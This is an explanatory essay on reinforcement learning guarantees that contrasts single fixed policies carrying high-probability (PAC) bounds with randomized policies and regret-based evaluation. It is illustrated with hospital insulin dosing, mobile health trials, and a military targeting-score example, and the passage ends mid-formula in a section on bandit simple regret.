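# Fixed policies with high-probability guarantees versus randomized and average-case policies in high-stakes reinforcement learning

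## Policies, chance and what a guarantee covers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The program receives numerical rewards for what happens along the way, and it tries to find the method of deciding that earns the most in total. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robots, power systems and medical treatment.

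Before a hospital or an army relies on such a program, it will want some assurance about how the program will perform. Mathematical proofs can provide this, but they guarantee different things. Some algorithms output a single decision rule, with a proof that it is very probably close to the best available. Others come with a proof about average performance, where the average may be over the whole learning period or over a random choice among many rules. Researchers disagree about which kind of guarantee suits high-stakes work. Following the disagreement requires a few definitions, which clarify what each proof averages over.

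### A hospital choosing doses

In hospital insulin treatment, too little insulin leaves a patient's blood glucose too high, too much can push it dangerously low, and the right dose changes from day to day. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a dosing program from the records of 12,981 inpatients. They divided each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime, then had the program recommend doses for 16 inpatients over five days. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, and mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no comparison group, so some or all of the fall may have come from hospital care in general.

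From here on, the example is a simplified version of this hospital. Each patient stays five days, and the program chooses a dose in each of the seven daily periods, making 35 decisions per stay.

The *state* is the patient information the program has when it chooses a dose: recent glucose readings, earlier doses, laboratory results and the time of day. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is 1 if the patient's glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L until the next decision, and 0 otherwise. (Wang and colleagues use the same target range but a more elaborate reward.) An *episode* is one complete series of decisions, here one patient's stay. This reward is cruder than a hospital should accept, because it gives a slightly high reading the same score as a life-threatening low one. A guarantee about reward protects patients only to the extent that the designers included the right things in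 the reward.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these parts. For episodes of limited length, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by the possible states, the possible actions, the number of steps, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the states that may come next. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. If a long-acting dose from yesterday still affects today's glucose, today's state has to include that dose.

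A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Its *value* is the expected total reward, averaged over the people it meets:

V(π) = E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₃₅)

Here π stands for the policy, r₁ for the reward after the first decision, and E for the average over the patients who might arrive, the ways they might respond, and any random choices the policy itself makes. The *optimality gap* is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in use:

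Δ = V(best) − V(π)

If the best policy would keep patients in range for an average of 30 of the 35 periods, and the hospital's policy averages 27, the gap is 3 periods per stay.

Value is an average, so policies with the same value can produce very different outcomes for individual patients. A policy with a value of 27 might keep every patient in range for 27 periods, or it might give nine patients in ten 30 good periods and the tenth none. A policy's value also depends on the population. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a dosing policy trained on 5,228 patients. Its estimated mean reward, on the study's own scale, was 0.0 for 920 further patients and −0.63 for 649 patients in an external validation, and its estimated lead over the clinicians shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. In the Shanghai trial, physicians overruled about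 one recommendation in ten, so the policy that treated patients combined the program's decisions with the physicians', and its value may differ from that of the program alone.

### Fixed, deterministic and single

People who ask for "one reliable policy" may mean any of three properties, and a policy can have one without the others.

A *fixed policy* is a rule that the hospital applies in every case and no longer revises as results come in. A learning program, by contrast, revises its policy from patient to patient. A fixed policy can still give different doses to different patients, or to the same patient on different days.

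A *deterministic policy* always takes the same action in the same state. A *stochastic policy* chooses its action at random, with set probabilities, in at least one state. For instance, it might choose 8 units with probability 0.7 and 10 units with probability 0.3. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) see no reason to rule out stochastic policies in most applications, but they give clinical treatment as a case where choosing actions at random may be inappropriate.

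A hospital can also use a single policy or a *mixture policy*, which is a set of policies from which it draws one at random to follow.

The rule that gives 8 or 10 units with set probabilities is a single fixed policy, but it is stochastic. Many learning algorithms instead use a policy that is deterministic at any given moment but changes over time. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) presents one that recalculates its policy after every episode, and in each state that policy takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. A mixture of two deterministic policies is a third case. Each patient is treated under one of the two policies, so two patients in the same state may get different doses.

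With a mixture, it makes a large difference how often the hospital draws. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024), the draw takes place afresh at the start of every episode, so each new patient brings a new draw. The definitions in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) and *Double Duality* (2024) have the user draw one policy and then carry out only that one, which leaves open whether the next patient brings another draw. The formula for the value is the same in every case, a weighted average of the values of the policies in the set. Suppose policy A has a value of 30, policy B has a value of 20, and each has probability one half:

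V(mixture) = ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25

If the hospital draws a new policy at random for each patient, its average over many patients settles near 25. If it draws once for everybody, its average settles near either 30 or 20. After that one draw, the hospital is using a single fixed policy, and only the choice of that policy was random. Jamieson's university lecture *Online Reinforcement Learning* describes a standard way to get a final policy from a learning algorithm that also uses a single draw, picking one at random from all the policies the algorithm used while it was learning.

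The draw can also happen at every decision. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this "step mixture" from an "episodic mixture", which keeps one policy for the whole episode. Under a step mixture, a patient may get A's dose at breakfast and B's dose at lunch. A step mixture is an ordinary stochastic policy, and its value need not be the average of the two policies' values, because A's breakfast dose may leave the patient in a state that B's lunch dose suits badly.

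### Three sources of chance

Chance enters at three points between the start of learning and a patient's recovery.

Chance enters through the training data. The algorithm learns from particular patients who happened to respond in particular ways. With other patients from the same year, it would have produced a different policy, perhaps a much worse one.

Chance enters through the random choice of a policy or an action. An algorithm may randomly choose the policy it returns, a mixture may choose a policy for each patient, and a stochastic policy chooses each dose.

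Chance also affects individual outcomes. Two patients in the same state can respond differently to the same dose, and no guarantee about the policy removes that variation.

A guarantee may average over any of these, and the wording does not always make it obvious. Li and colleagues study a hospital-like situation in which a learner starts with a reliable existing policy and must keep the value of its policy above a threshold in every episode, with high probability, while it looks for something better. One of their algorithms, EpsMix, uses an episodic mixture. Suppose the threshold is 25, the data support a value of at least 27 for the existing protocol, and they support only 15 for a promising new policy. EpsMix then gives the new policy to each patient with probability one sixth, because

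⅙ × 15 + ⅚ × 27 = 25

The guarantee applies to the random mixture of policies as a whole. Li and colleagues point out that the policy drawn for a particular patient may have a value below the threshold.

Their other algorithm, StepMix, randomizes at a single decision between two policies that agree everywhere else, and they regard it as the more conservative of the two algorithms. But randomizing at that decision has exactly the same effect on the patient as choosing between the two policies on admission with the same probabilities. The value of StepMix's policy stays above the threshold because it is averaged over the random choice, so a patient who gets the worse policy may have an expected outcome below the threshold.

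### Regret and the two PAC guarantees

*Regret* is the sum of the optimality gaps over all episodes played so far. After n patients it is

R(n) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where Δ₁ is the gap of the policy that treated the first patient, and so on. A regret bound puts a ceiling on this sum. An expected-regret bound limits the average of R(n) over all the ways the learning process might have gone. Chen and colleagues spell out what that average takes in: the states in which episodes begin, the transitions from state to state, and the algorithm's own random choices. A high-probability regret bound says instead that R(n) stays under its ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05.

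PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The "approximately" is a tolerance ε on the optimality gap, and the "probably" is the 1 − δ. The literature attaches the name to two different promises. Jamieson and Chen and colleagues use it for a promise about the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, the *output PAC guarantee*:

Pr( V(best) − V(output) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Dann and colleagues use it for a promise about the number of episodes that go badly. Write N(ε) for the number of episodes with a gap above ε, counted over an unlimited run, and F(ε, δ) for a bound that the theorem states in advance (it also depends on the size of the problem). The *mistake-count PAC guarantee* is then

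Pr( N(ε) ≤ F(ε, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the hospital treats 200 patients while the program learns. The gap is 6 periods for the first 50 patients, 2 for the next 100 and 0.5 for the last 50. The regret is 300 + 200 + 25 = 525 periods. With ε set at 1, the mistake count so far is 150 episodes. The program then outputs a final policy with a gap of 0.5, which is within tolerance. The output PAC guarantee covers only this final gap, and Jamieson notes that it leaves out the loss from playing bad policies during training.

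The table shows how three of these guarantees treat each source of chance. "Averaged" means good and bad luck may cancel out. "Within 1 − δ" means the guarantee holds for all but a fraction δ of possible runs.

| Guarantee | Training data | Random choice of policy or action | What happens to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-regret bound | Averaged | Averaged | Averaged |
| High-probability regret bound | Within 1 − δ | Averaged if the draw is part of the policy, otherwise within 1 − δ | Averaged |
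| Output PAC guarantee | Within 1 − δ | Averaged if the draw is part of the policy, otherwise within 1 − δ | Averaged |

The middle column has a split entry because drawing once differs from drawing afresh each time. If the algorithm draws one policy and returns it, the guarantee is about that policy, and a bad draw counts towards δ. If the algorithm returns a mixture or a stochastic policy, the later draws for patients and doses are part of the policy, and its value already averages over them.

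An expected-regret bound of 20 allows a regret of 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining run, since the average is 19.9. A regret bound that holds with probability 0.95 is exceeded with probability at most 0.05, but it does not limit how large the regret can be when that happens.

All three entries in the last column are the same because regret and both PAC guarantees use values, and a value is already an average over patients' responses. Chen and colleagues make this choice explicit in a simpler problem without states, where they compute regret from each action's mean reward to remove the noise in the rewards people actually receive. Their regret for a full MDP still depends on the state in which each episode began, whereas Dann and colleagues average over the starting state too. While the program is still learning, a patient's response also becomes training data and changes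 the policy for later patients, but that effect falls under the first column.

An output PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 means that if a hospital could repeat the whole training process many times, with fresh patients each time, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a policy whose average result is within ε of the best. The 95% is easy to misread as the share of patients who will do well. Because a hospital trains only once, all its patients are treated under the same policy, whether or not that policy is within ε of the best.

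### When chance brings no benefit

If the hospital knew the MDP exactly, it would not need random choices, because some deterministic policy always achieves the highest possible value, whatever state the patient starts in. Roijers and colleagues state this classical theorem for processes without a fixed end, and Chen and colleagues state its counterpart for episodes of limited length.

Working backwards from the last decision shows why. At that decision, the hospital picks the dose with the highest reward in each state. At the decision before, it adds each dose's immediate reward to the expected value of the states the dose may lead to, and picks the highest total. It repeats this step until it reaches the first decision. Randomizing cannot improve on any of these choices, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it can only match the best dose if it chooses between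 equally good ones. For example, if the expected number of further periods in range is 12 with 8 units and 11 with 10 units, tossing a fair coin between them gives 11.5. The same argument applies to mixtures, since a mixture's value is the average of its members' values and at least one member must be as good as the mixture.

This calculation produces a single, fixed, deterministic policy, and there is little reason to dispute using it for an ordinary MDP with a known model. Disagreement arises when one of the theorem's conditions fails. A hospital that does not know how patients respond has to learn by giving some of them doses whose effects are still uncertain, and it may never have enough data to identify the best policy. A limit on the average number of low readings can make a mixture better than any deterministic policy. In defence, an opponent may watch what a deterministic policy does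 and prepare for it.

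## The case for deploying one fixed policy with a high-confidence guarantee

When a hospital knows the model, it can compute the best policy and use it unchanged. Some researchers want something close to this even when a program has to learn from limited data: one policy, settled before it goes into use, with a proof that it is very probably near-optimal. The case for this rests on four premises:

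1. Learning and deployment are separate stages, and deployment uses one policy.
2. Later successes cannot make up for some errors.
3. The people a policy affects do not experience its average.
4. A coin flip between treatments, or between uses of force, is hard to justify to the people it affects.

The premises come from different authors. Most of them defend only one or two, and some would not accept the conclusion.

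### Learning first, then using one policy

Brunskill (2010), in *When Policies Can Be Trusted*, illustrates the first premise with a patient who stays in hospital while a program tunes the drug doses. Poor doses are tolerable there because staff are monitoring the patient, but a mistake could be severe once the patient is far from medical facilities. Knowing when the tuning can stop is therefore much more important than limiting losses during tuning. Brunskill sees the same pattern in epilepsy management, game playing and space robots.

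Under Brunskill's stopping rule, the program estimates the total future reward for each dose in each state, with a margin of error. In each state, it lowers the highest estimate by its margin and raises the others by theirs. If every state's top dose still ranks first, learning ends, and the policy is optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that in one state the estimates are 12 further periods in range for 8 units and 11 for 10 units. With margins of 0.6, the adjusted figures are 11.4 and 11.6, so 10 units might be the better dose and learning continues. With margins of 0.4, they are 11.6 and 11.4, and the choice in that state is settled.

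This standard is stricter than an output PAC guarantee, which accepts any policy within ε of the best. It also requires a lot of data. The margins have to shrink to half the smallest difference between the best and second-best actions in any state, and halving that difference roughly quadruples the data needed. For a test problem with only nine states, Brunskill's formula gives about 5 million observations of every action in every state, even with δ set at a lenient 0.5. Brunskill acknowledges that such bounds need more work before they are practical.

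Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, keep the two stages but study problems with one decision per patient. Their algorithm observes the results of T patient-treatment pairs, then returns one policy, which is judged only by its optimality gap. With high probability, the gap is below a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes about four times as many observations. Because results during the experiment don't count, the designers can recruit unusual patients, such as people with rare diseases, when their responses are more informative. In tests on warfarin dosing, this approach needed fewer observations than the usual methods to learn a good policy.

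Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, makes a broader argument. Regret, on this view, suits a learner that will be in use for a long time and can afford occasional mistakes. Steier gives three cases where it does not fit:

- A clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges.
- A self-driving car has to perform reliably from the outset.
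- A hospital should not deploy a policy learned from its records unless it can certify, with a stated level of confidence, that the policy improves on current practice.

Only the hospital case is about a finished policy. An output PAC guarantee doesn't limit harm to the people in the trial, and it doesn't cover a car still learning on the road. Even the hospital needs a slightly different guarantee. Suppose the best possible policy keeps patients in range for 30 periods, the current protocol achieves 29, and ε is 2. A new policy that achieves 28 satisfies the PAC guarantee but is worse than the current protocol. The hospital would need a smaller ε or a direct bound on the difference from its current protocol.

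### Errors that later successes cannot offset

Dann and colleagues object that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. The regret is 300 whether 10 patients each get a policy with a gap of 30 periods or 300 patients each get one with a gap of 1. They argue that in drug treatment it matters whether the harm is rare severe complications or common minor side effects. They add that regret bounds grow with the number of episodes, so a learner with an optimal bound could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients, provided such cases become rare enough.

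Counting mistakes only partly solves this. With ε set at 2, the count is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, which seems right. With ε set at 0.5, the counts are 10 and 300, so the severe case looks better. Dann and colleagues therefore propose a uniform-PAC guarantee, which limits the count for every ε at once.

A similar problem arises with safety limits. In a constrained MDP, the learner maximizes reward while keeping the expected value of some cost within a limit. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, examine a common family of algorithms that do this by adding an adjustable penalty for the cost. The existing bounds for these algorithms let a safe episode cancel an unsafe one. Suppose the limit is an average of one dangerously low reading per hospital stay, and the algorithm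 alternates between a policy that causes two and a policy that causes none. The excesses of +1 and −1 cancel, so their total after 200 patients is zero, while the violations alone total 100.

Müller and colleagues do not consider it safe in practice to let safe episodes cancel out violations in others. Their algorithm keeps the total violation, counted without cancellation, to roughly the square root of the number of episodes. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), earlier methods of this kind guarantee only that the average policy is safe, and they can be unsafe in half of the episodes. That paper's algorithm makes the share of episodes with a violation of at least ε shrink towards zero. It cannot make every episode safe, because without further assumptions an algorithm can identify an unsafe action only by trying it.

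These results support the second premise, but they do not require a single fixed policy. Müller and colleagues, for example, prove their bound for an algorithm that is still exploring.

### People do not experience the average

A patient about to start treatment gets little reassurance from the average result of the last thousand patients, especially if the policy has changed since then. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, note that performance can vary drastically during learning and that most algorithms give little information about the current policy before using it. They see this as a serious limitation in health care. Before each episode, their algorithms issue a certificate that bounds the policy's optimality gap and its reward, so that staff can intervene if the bounds are too poor. Each certificate covers only the policy for that episode, which may change before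 the next one.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that expected value, which is an average over many separate runs, may be a poor guide to what happens in one long run. A process is called non-ergodic when the average over many runs differs from the average over time within a single run. Suppose each round multiplies an investor's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average over a large group of investors grows by 5% per round. But one good round and one bad round together multiply the money by 0.9, so almost every investor eventually loses nearly everything. Baumann and colleagues conclude that anyone who cares how an individual agent performs in deployment should not simply maximize expected value in such cases. The argument applies more naturally to a single machine that runs for years than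 to the hospital example, where rewards add up over a short stay and do not compound.

The third premise is awkward for supporters of PAC guarantees, because these guarantees also concern expected value, and a near-optimal policy can still leave some patients with terrible outcomes. Anyone who accepts the premise should want a guarantee about individuals, or at least about groups.

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, offer a guarantee for groups. They write that people in medicine and the military may worry that a new policy learned from data will make things worse for some of those it affects, even if it does well overall.

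Jia and colleagues' example is the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used during the Vietnam War. It condensed 169 indicators into a security score from 1 to 5 for each region. Air Force commanders consulted the scores when choosing targets for air strikes, and regions with low scores had the highest priority. Earlier research had found that the strikes were largely counterproductive and increased insurgent activity. Jia and colleagues asked whether the data available at the time could have produced a better scoring system.

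They looked for the system with the best expected results, subject to a limit on the risk of harm. To measure that risk, they calculated the probability that each kind of region would do worse under the new scores than under the old ones, then averaged these probabilities over all regions. Under this limit, a large gain in one region cannot offset harm in another. But because the limit applies to an average, a 5% limit allows a system that is expected to harm up to about 5% of regions, and it doesn't cap how severe that harm can be. The resulting system rated most regions as more secure and gave more weight to economic and political factors.

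To keep the system transparent, Jia and colleagues revised its decision tables but left the hierarchy that combines them unchanged. The original system was deterministic and always gave regions with the same inputs the same score. The data therefore contained no direct comparison between similar regions with different scores, so the analysis had to extrapolate to predict the effects of new scores. Their probabilities are also Bayesian and describe how likely harm is given the data and a statistical model, whereas the δ in a PAC guarantee limits how often the training process would fail if repeated.

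### Coin flips between treatments

The objection to randomizing comes up most often in discussions of medicine. Roijers and colleagues, whose example is clinical treatment, write that stochastic policies can be "clearly undesirable or even unethical". Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, study problems with a limited budget in which the decision-maker cannot observe the true state directly. They report that people sometimes prefer deterministic policies, even suboptimal ones, because they are easier to implement. They add that choosing treatments at random for identical patients is "generally not allowed".

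Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, similarly claim that assigning probabilities to the treatments for a given health state is often neither legal nor ethically acceptable. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, expect randomized policies to meet resistance and create liability problems, since no legal framework exists for randomized decisions. They also raise concerns about accountability and reproducibility, but accept that a randomized policy can sometimes do strictly better in expectation than a deterministic one.

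These technical works all state the objection in a few sentences and do not develop it. One way to develop it is to consider what a doctor could tell a patient. Under a deterministic policy, the doctor can explain that patients in this condition get 8 units because the evidence favours that dose. If the policy is stochastic and the patient in the next bed got 10 units, the doctor cannot point to any difference between the two patients. The patient's complaint is fairly weak if the hospital does not know which dose is better, since the patient loses nothing in expectation. It is much stronger if the hospital knows that one treatment is worse and gives it to some patients anyway because the average stays within a limit.

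Clinical trials assign treatments at random, normally with the patients' consent and when doctors are uncertain which treatment is better. The claim that randomizing is "generally not allowed" is therefore plausible for routine care but too broad for medicine as a whole.

Researchers who make the same argument about the use of force are harder to find. Jia and colleagues share the concern about harm to some regions, but they do not discuss coin flips. The military half of the fourth premise is therefore mostly an analogy with the medical half. The analogy is somewhat persuasive, because a commander who bombed one of two similar villages on the basis of a random number would struggle to justify the choice to the survivors. But a military opponent, unlike a disease, may deliberately exploit predictable behaviour.

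Outside these two fields, the usual complaint about randomized policies is that they are unpredictable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. This concern is about safety and has little to do with fairness between people in the same situation.

### A mixture that passes an average test

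An example shows why someone might distrust a guarantee about an average. A hospital can pick one of a learning algorithm's past policies at random or, as *Beyond No Regret* (2021) notes, average them into a mixture. Suppose there are 100 candidates, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 95 have an optimality gap of 0.01, and the other 5 are harmful, with a gap of 0.80. The average gap is

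(95 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.80) / 100 = 0.0495

The mixture therefore passes a test that requires an average gap of at most 0.05, although the 5 harmful policies account for about 80% of its average gap. The effect on patients depends on how often the hospital draws a policy. The table assumes 10,000 patients.

| | One draw for everybody | A new draw for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one patient gets a harmful policy | 1 in 20 | Practically certain |
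| Patients under a harmful policy | None or all 10,000 | About 500 |
| Expected sum of the gaps | 495 | 495 |
| Actual sum of the gaps | 100 or 8,000 | Close to 495 |

With one draw, there is a 1 in 20 chance that every patient gets a harmful policy. With a new draw for each patient, about 5% of patients will get one, but it is practically impossible that all of them will. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe should therefore prefer new draws, while someone who mainly objects to treating similar patients differently should prefer the single draw.

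An output PAC guarantee can hold even when the algorithm returns a mixture that puts about 500 patients under harmful policies. With ε = 0.05, the mixture's gap is always 0.0495, so it satisfies the guarantee for any δ. If the algorithm instead draws one policy from the mixture and returns it, the gap is within ε with probability 0.95, which satisfies the guarantee for δ = 0.05 but not for δ = 0.01.

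Supporters of a single reliable policy would want the hospital to find one of the 95 good candidates and use it for every patient. With a difference this large, testing could help a great deal. If the hospital draws three candidates independently and can reliably identify the best, it ends up with a harmful policy only when all three are harmful, which has probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But testing on patients exposes some of them to harmful policies, and testing on old records works only if the records are informative enough. The hospital could instead use an algorithm with a guarantee for the final policy it produces.

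### Two separate claims

The case for one reliable policy combines an objection to randomizing with a demand for high-probability bounds. A reader can accept either without the other.

Avoiding randomization does not provide a high-probability bound. Suppose the same 100 policies are all deterministic, and each is the one the algorithm would produce from one of 100 equally likely sets of training data. The hospital trains once and uses the resulting policy for everybody, so patients in the same state always get the same dose. This satisfies the fourth premise, but there is still a 1 in 20 chance that everybody gets a harmful policy, because the policy depends on which training data the hospital happened to have.

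High-probability bounds can also apply when the policy is randomized. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024), which studies learning from human feedback, proves such a bound for a policy drawn at random from those the algorithm used. If the algorithm's regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound on the drawn policy holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives PAC-type guarantees for both randomized and deterministic policies.

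Sometimes only a randomized policy can guarantee an improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) studies how to improve on an existing policy without an exact model of the environment. In one of its examples, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to improve on the existing one, but choosing between two actions with equal probability guarantees an improvement of ½.

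A simple medical case gives the same numbers. Suppose a hospital knows that one of two new drugs would improve a patient's result by 1 and the other would make no difference, but it does not know which one works. If it gives everybody drug A, the guaranteed improvement is 0, because A may be the useless one. If it flips a coin for each patient, the expected improvement is ½ whichever drug works. About half the patients will still get the useless drug, so the guarantee covers the average over coin flips and not the result for any particular patient. If the hospital cannot learn more before treatment, it has to choose between a guaranteed average improvement and giving all similar patients the same drug.

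## The case for judging a learner by its total performance

A hospital can often find out which treatment works only by giving it to patients. Researchers who judge a learner by its regret argue that these patients' health matters as much as the health of people who arrive after learning ends, yet an output PAC guarantee does not account for it. They also argue that patients, technology and habits change, so a program that stops learning will fall behind.

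### Patients treated during learning

Suppose a hospital compares two insulin doses in 1,000 patients, and each patient given the worse dose spends 6 fewer periods in range. An even split gives 500 patients the worse dose, for a regret of 3,000 periods. An algorithm that shifts patients towards whichever dose is doing better might give the worse dose to only 50, for a regret of 300. If each design identifies the better dose with probability at least 0.95, both satisfy the same output PAC guarantee, even though patients in the even split lose ten times as many periods in range. Steier's objection to trials that keep assigning a harmful treatment therefore supports judging a learner by its regret.

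The even split does have an advantage. It collects more data on the worse dose, so it is less likely to end with the wrong recommendation. Suppose it errs once in 1,000 trials and the adaptive algorithm errs once in 100. The expected gap of the recommended dose is then 0.006 periods for the even split and 0.06 for the adaptive algorithm. If m more patients will receive the recommended dose, and every patient counts equally, the expected total losses are

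Even split: 3,000 + 0.006m

Adaptive algorithm: 300 + 0.06m

These are equal when m is 50,000. The adaptive algorithm does less harm overall if there are fewer later patients than that, and the even split does less if there are more. So counting everyone equally doesn't by itself justify minimizing regret during the trial, because the hospital also needs a rough idea of how many people will use the result.

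Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, make a similar distinction. In a trial for a severe disease, every participant is ill and a wrong treatment does great harm, so the trial should keep its *cumulative regret* low. (Regret is usually called this when it needs to be distinguished from *simple regret*, the optimality gap of the final recommendation.) By contrast, a cosmetics company tests how well several creams moisturize the skin before it sells any, and it cares only about the quality of the one it finally sells.

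Some people will find it troubling that a sum of losses does not depend on who bears them. The first patients face the most uncertainty, and the results of their treatment mostly help others. Low-regret algorithms reduce this burden but cannot remove it, because any learner has to give some patients a treatment that currently looks worse, in case the early results were misleading.

### Health trials that learned as they ran

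Oralytics is a phone app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app with 79 participants. An algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each participant a prompt, making 140 decisions per person. The reward reflected how well the person brushed, adjusted for the prompt's likely effect on later brushing, because people start to ignore prompts that come too often.

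The algorithm used a form of *Thompson sampling*. It estimated the probability that a prompt was better than no prompt in the person's current state, then sent a prompt with roughly that probability. It sent one about half the time when the evidence was balanced and mostly took the better action as the evidence became clearer, so exploration faded without anyone having to choose a stopping point. The algorithm updated its estimates every Sunday with data from all participants. The researchers recruited only about five people every two weeks, so later participants started with a policy trained partly on earlier participants' data.

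To check whether the algorithm had really learned anything, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 states, assuming that prompts made no difference in that state, and compared the simulations with the real trial. The algorithm had learned that an evening prompt helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a morning prompt did not help people who were already brushing for about 100 seconds and had used the app. In a third state, the apparent benefit of prompts was no larger than chance could produce.

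This is good evidence of learning, but it does not establish that learning improved participants' dental health. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that Oralytics was a one-arm trial, so it had no fixed-policy group for comparison.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with high blood pressure to walk more, trained a separate policy for each user. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reported that seven of the first eight participants took more steps after the suggestions began than in the week before, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues later analysed 63 of the 91 users in *Did we personalize?* (2023), excluding those with too little usable data. For 18 of the 63, the algorithm's estimates pointed consistently in one direction, and for 13 of these the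 pattern was unlikely to be due to chance.

The HeartSteps designers accepted some extra regret to get data on both actions throughout the trial, which helps in designing the next version. They kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8, so the algorithm took the apparently worse action at least a fifth of the time, even when the evidence against it was clear.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a regret bound in practice, because regret compares the algorithm with an unknown optimal policy. PAC guarantees have the same problem, since the optimality gap is also measured against that policy.

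Learning during a trial also makes the results harder to analyse. When an algorithm pools data, one participant's responses affect the treatment of the next, so the participants are no longer statistically independent. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains that this generally invalidates the standard methods for analysing trials. Statisticians have developed replacement methods for trials that use some algorithms whose action probabilities change smoothly with the data, but not for most other algorithms.

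### Changing conditions

The PEARL trial compared a learner directly with a fixed policy. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report that they randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. The other three got a daily message encouraging them to walk. The app chose the message at random for one group, by a fixed rule for another, and for the third with a learning algorithm that the researchers retrained every week. The fixed rule was a stochastic policy that set the probability of each type of message from a survey participants completed at the start, and those probabilities never changed.

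Among the 7,711 people analyzed, daily steps in the first month rose by 238 more in the learning group than in the fixed-rule group. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen as the main test, the difference was 135 steps and no longer statistically significant. The fixed rule did no better than random messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that a policy fixed at the start works less well as people's routines, motivation and surroundings change.

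The trial cannot confirm that explanation. The fixed rule came from psychological theory and a survey, while the learning algorithm was trained on thousands of people's responses, so it may have performed better simply because it had better information. Its choices depended most on earlier step patterns, body weight and age, which hardly change in two months. A better test would freeze the learned policy after a few weeks and compare it with a copy that keeps learning.

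A fixed policy can respond when a person walks less this week, if the state includes recent step counts. But it cannot respond if people in the same state start to react differently to the same message, or if the program's aims change.

HeartSteps has gone through this more serious kind of change. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the first version used a wristband that later became unavailable, and the second moved to a different device, city and group of patients. For the third version, the team plans to measure how people feel about physical activity instead of counting their steps, because newer research suggests that feelings matter more for lasting habits. Gazi and colleagues conclude that such programs need continual redesign, but they want designers to make changes between deployments, since ad hoc changes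 during a trial make its results hard to replicate. A hospital could follow the same pattern with a series of fixed policies, within the rules on updating medical software.

A low-regret algorithm also does not automatically keep up with change. Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024), in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*, point out that any algorithm whose average regret per decision shrinks to zero must eventually stop exploring. If a treatment it no longer tries becomes the best one, the algorithm may take a long time to detect the change. The usual regret bounds assume that conditions stay the same, so the possibility of change is a better argument for continued exploration, such as the minimum probability of 0.2 in HeartSteps, than for low regret.

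### What low regret costs the final recommendation

In the example with two doses, the adaptive algorithm was more likely to recommend the wrong one. Bubeck and colleagues prove that this disadvantage is unavoidable in the long run. They study the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which each patient gets one of several treatments and there are no states. After n patients, the algorithm recommends one treatment.

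The best algorithms have an expected regret that grows only like ln n, the natural logarithm of n. To achieve this, they can give each inferior treatment to only about ln n patients. Suppose an algorithm's expected regret is at most a constant times some function f(n), whatever the success rates of the treatments. Take three or more treatments with different success rates, all below 100%. Then, for at least one way of assigning these success rates to the treatments,

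E(simple regret) ≥ ½ d × e^(−D·f(n))

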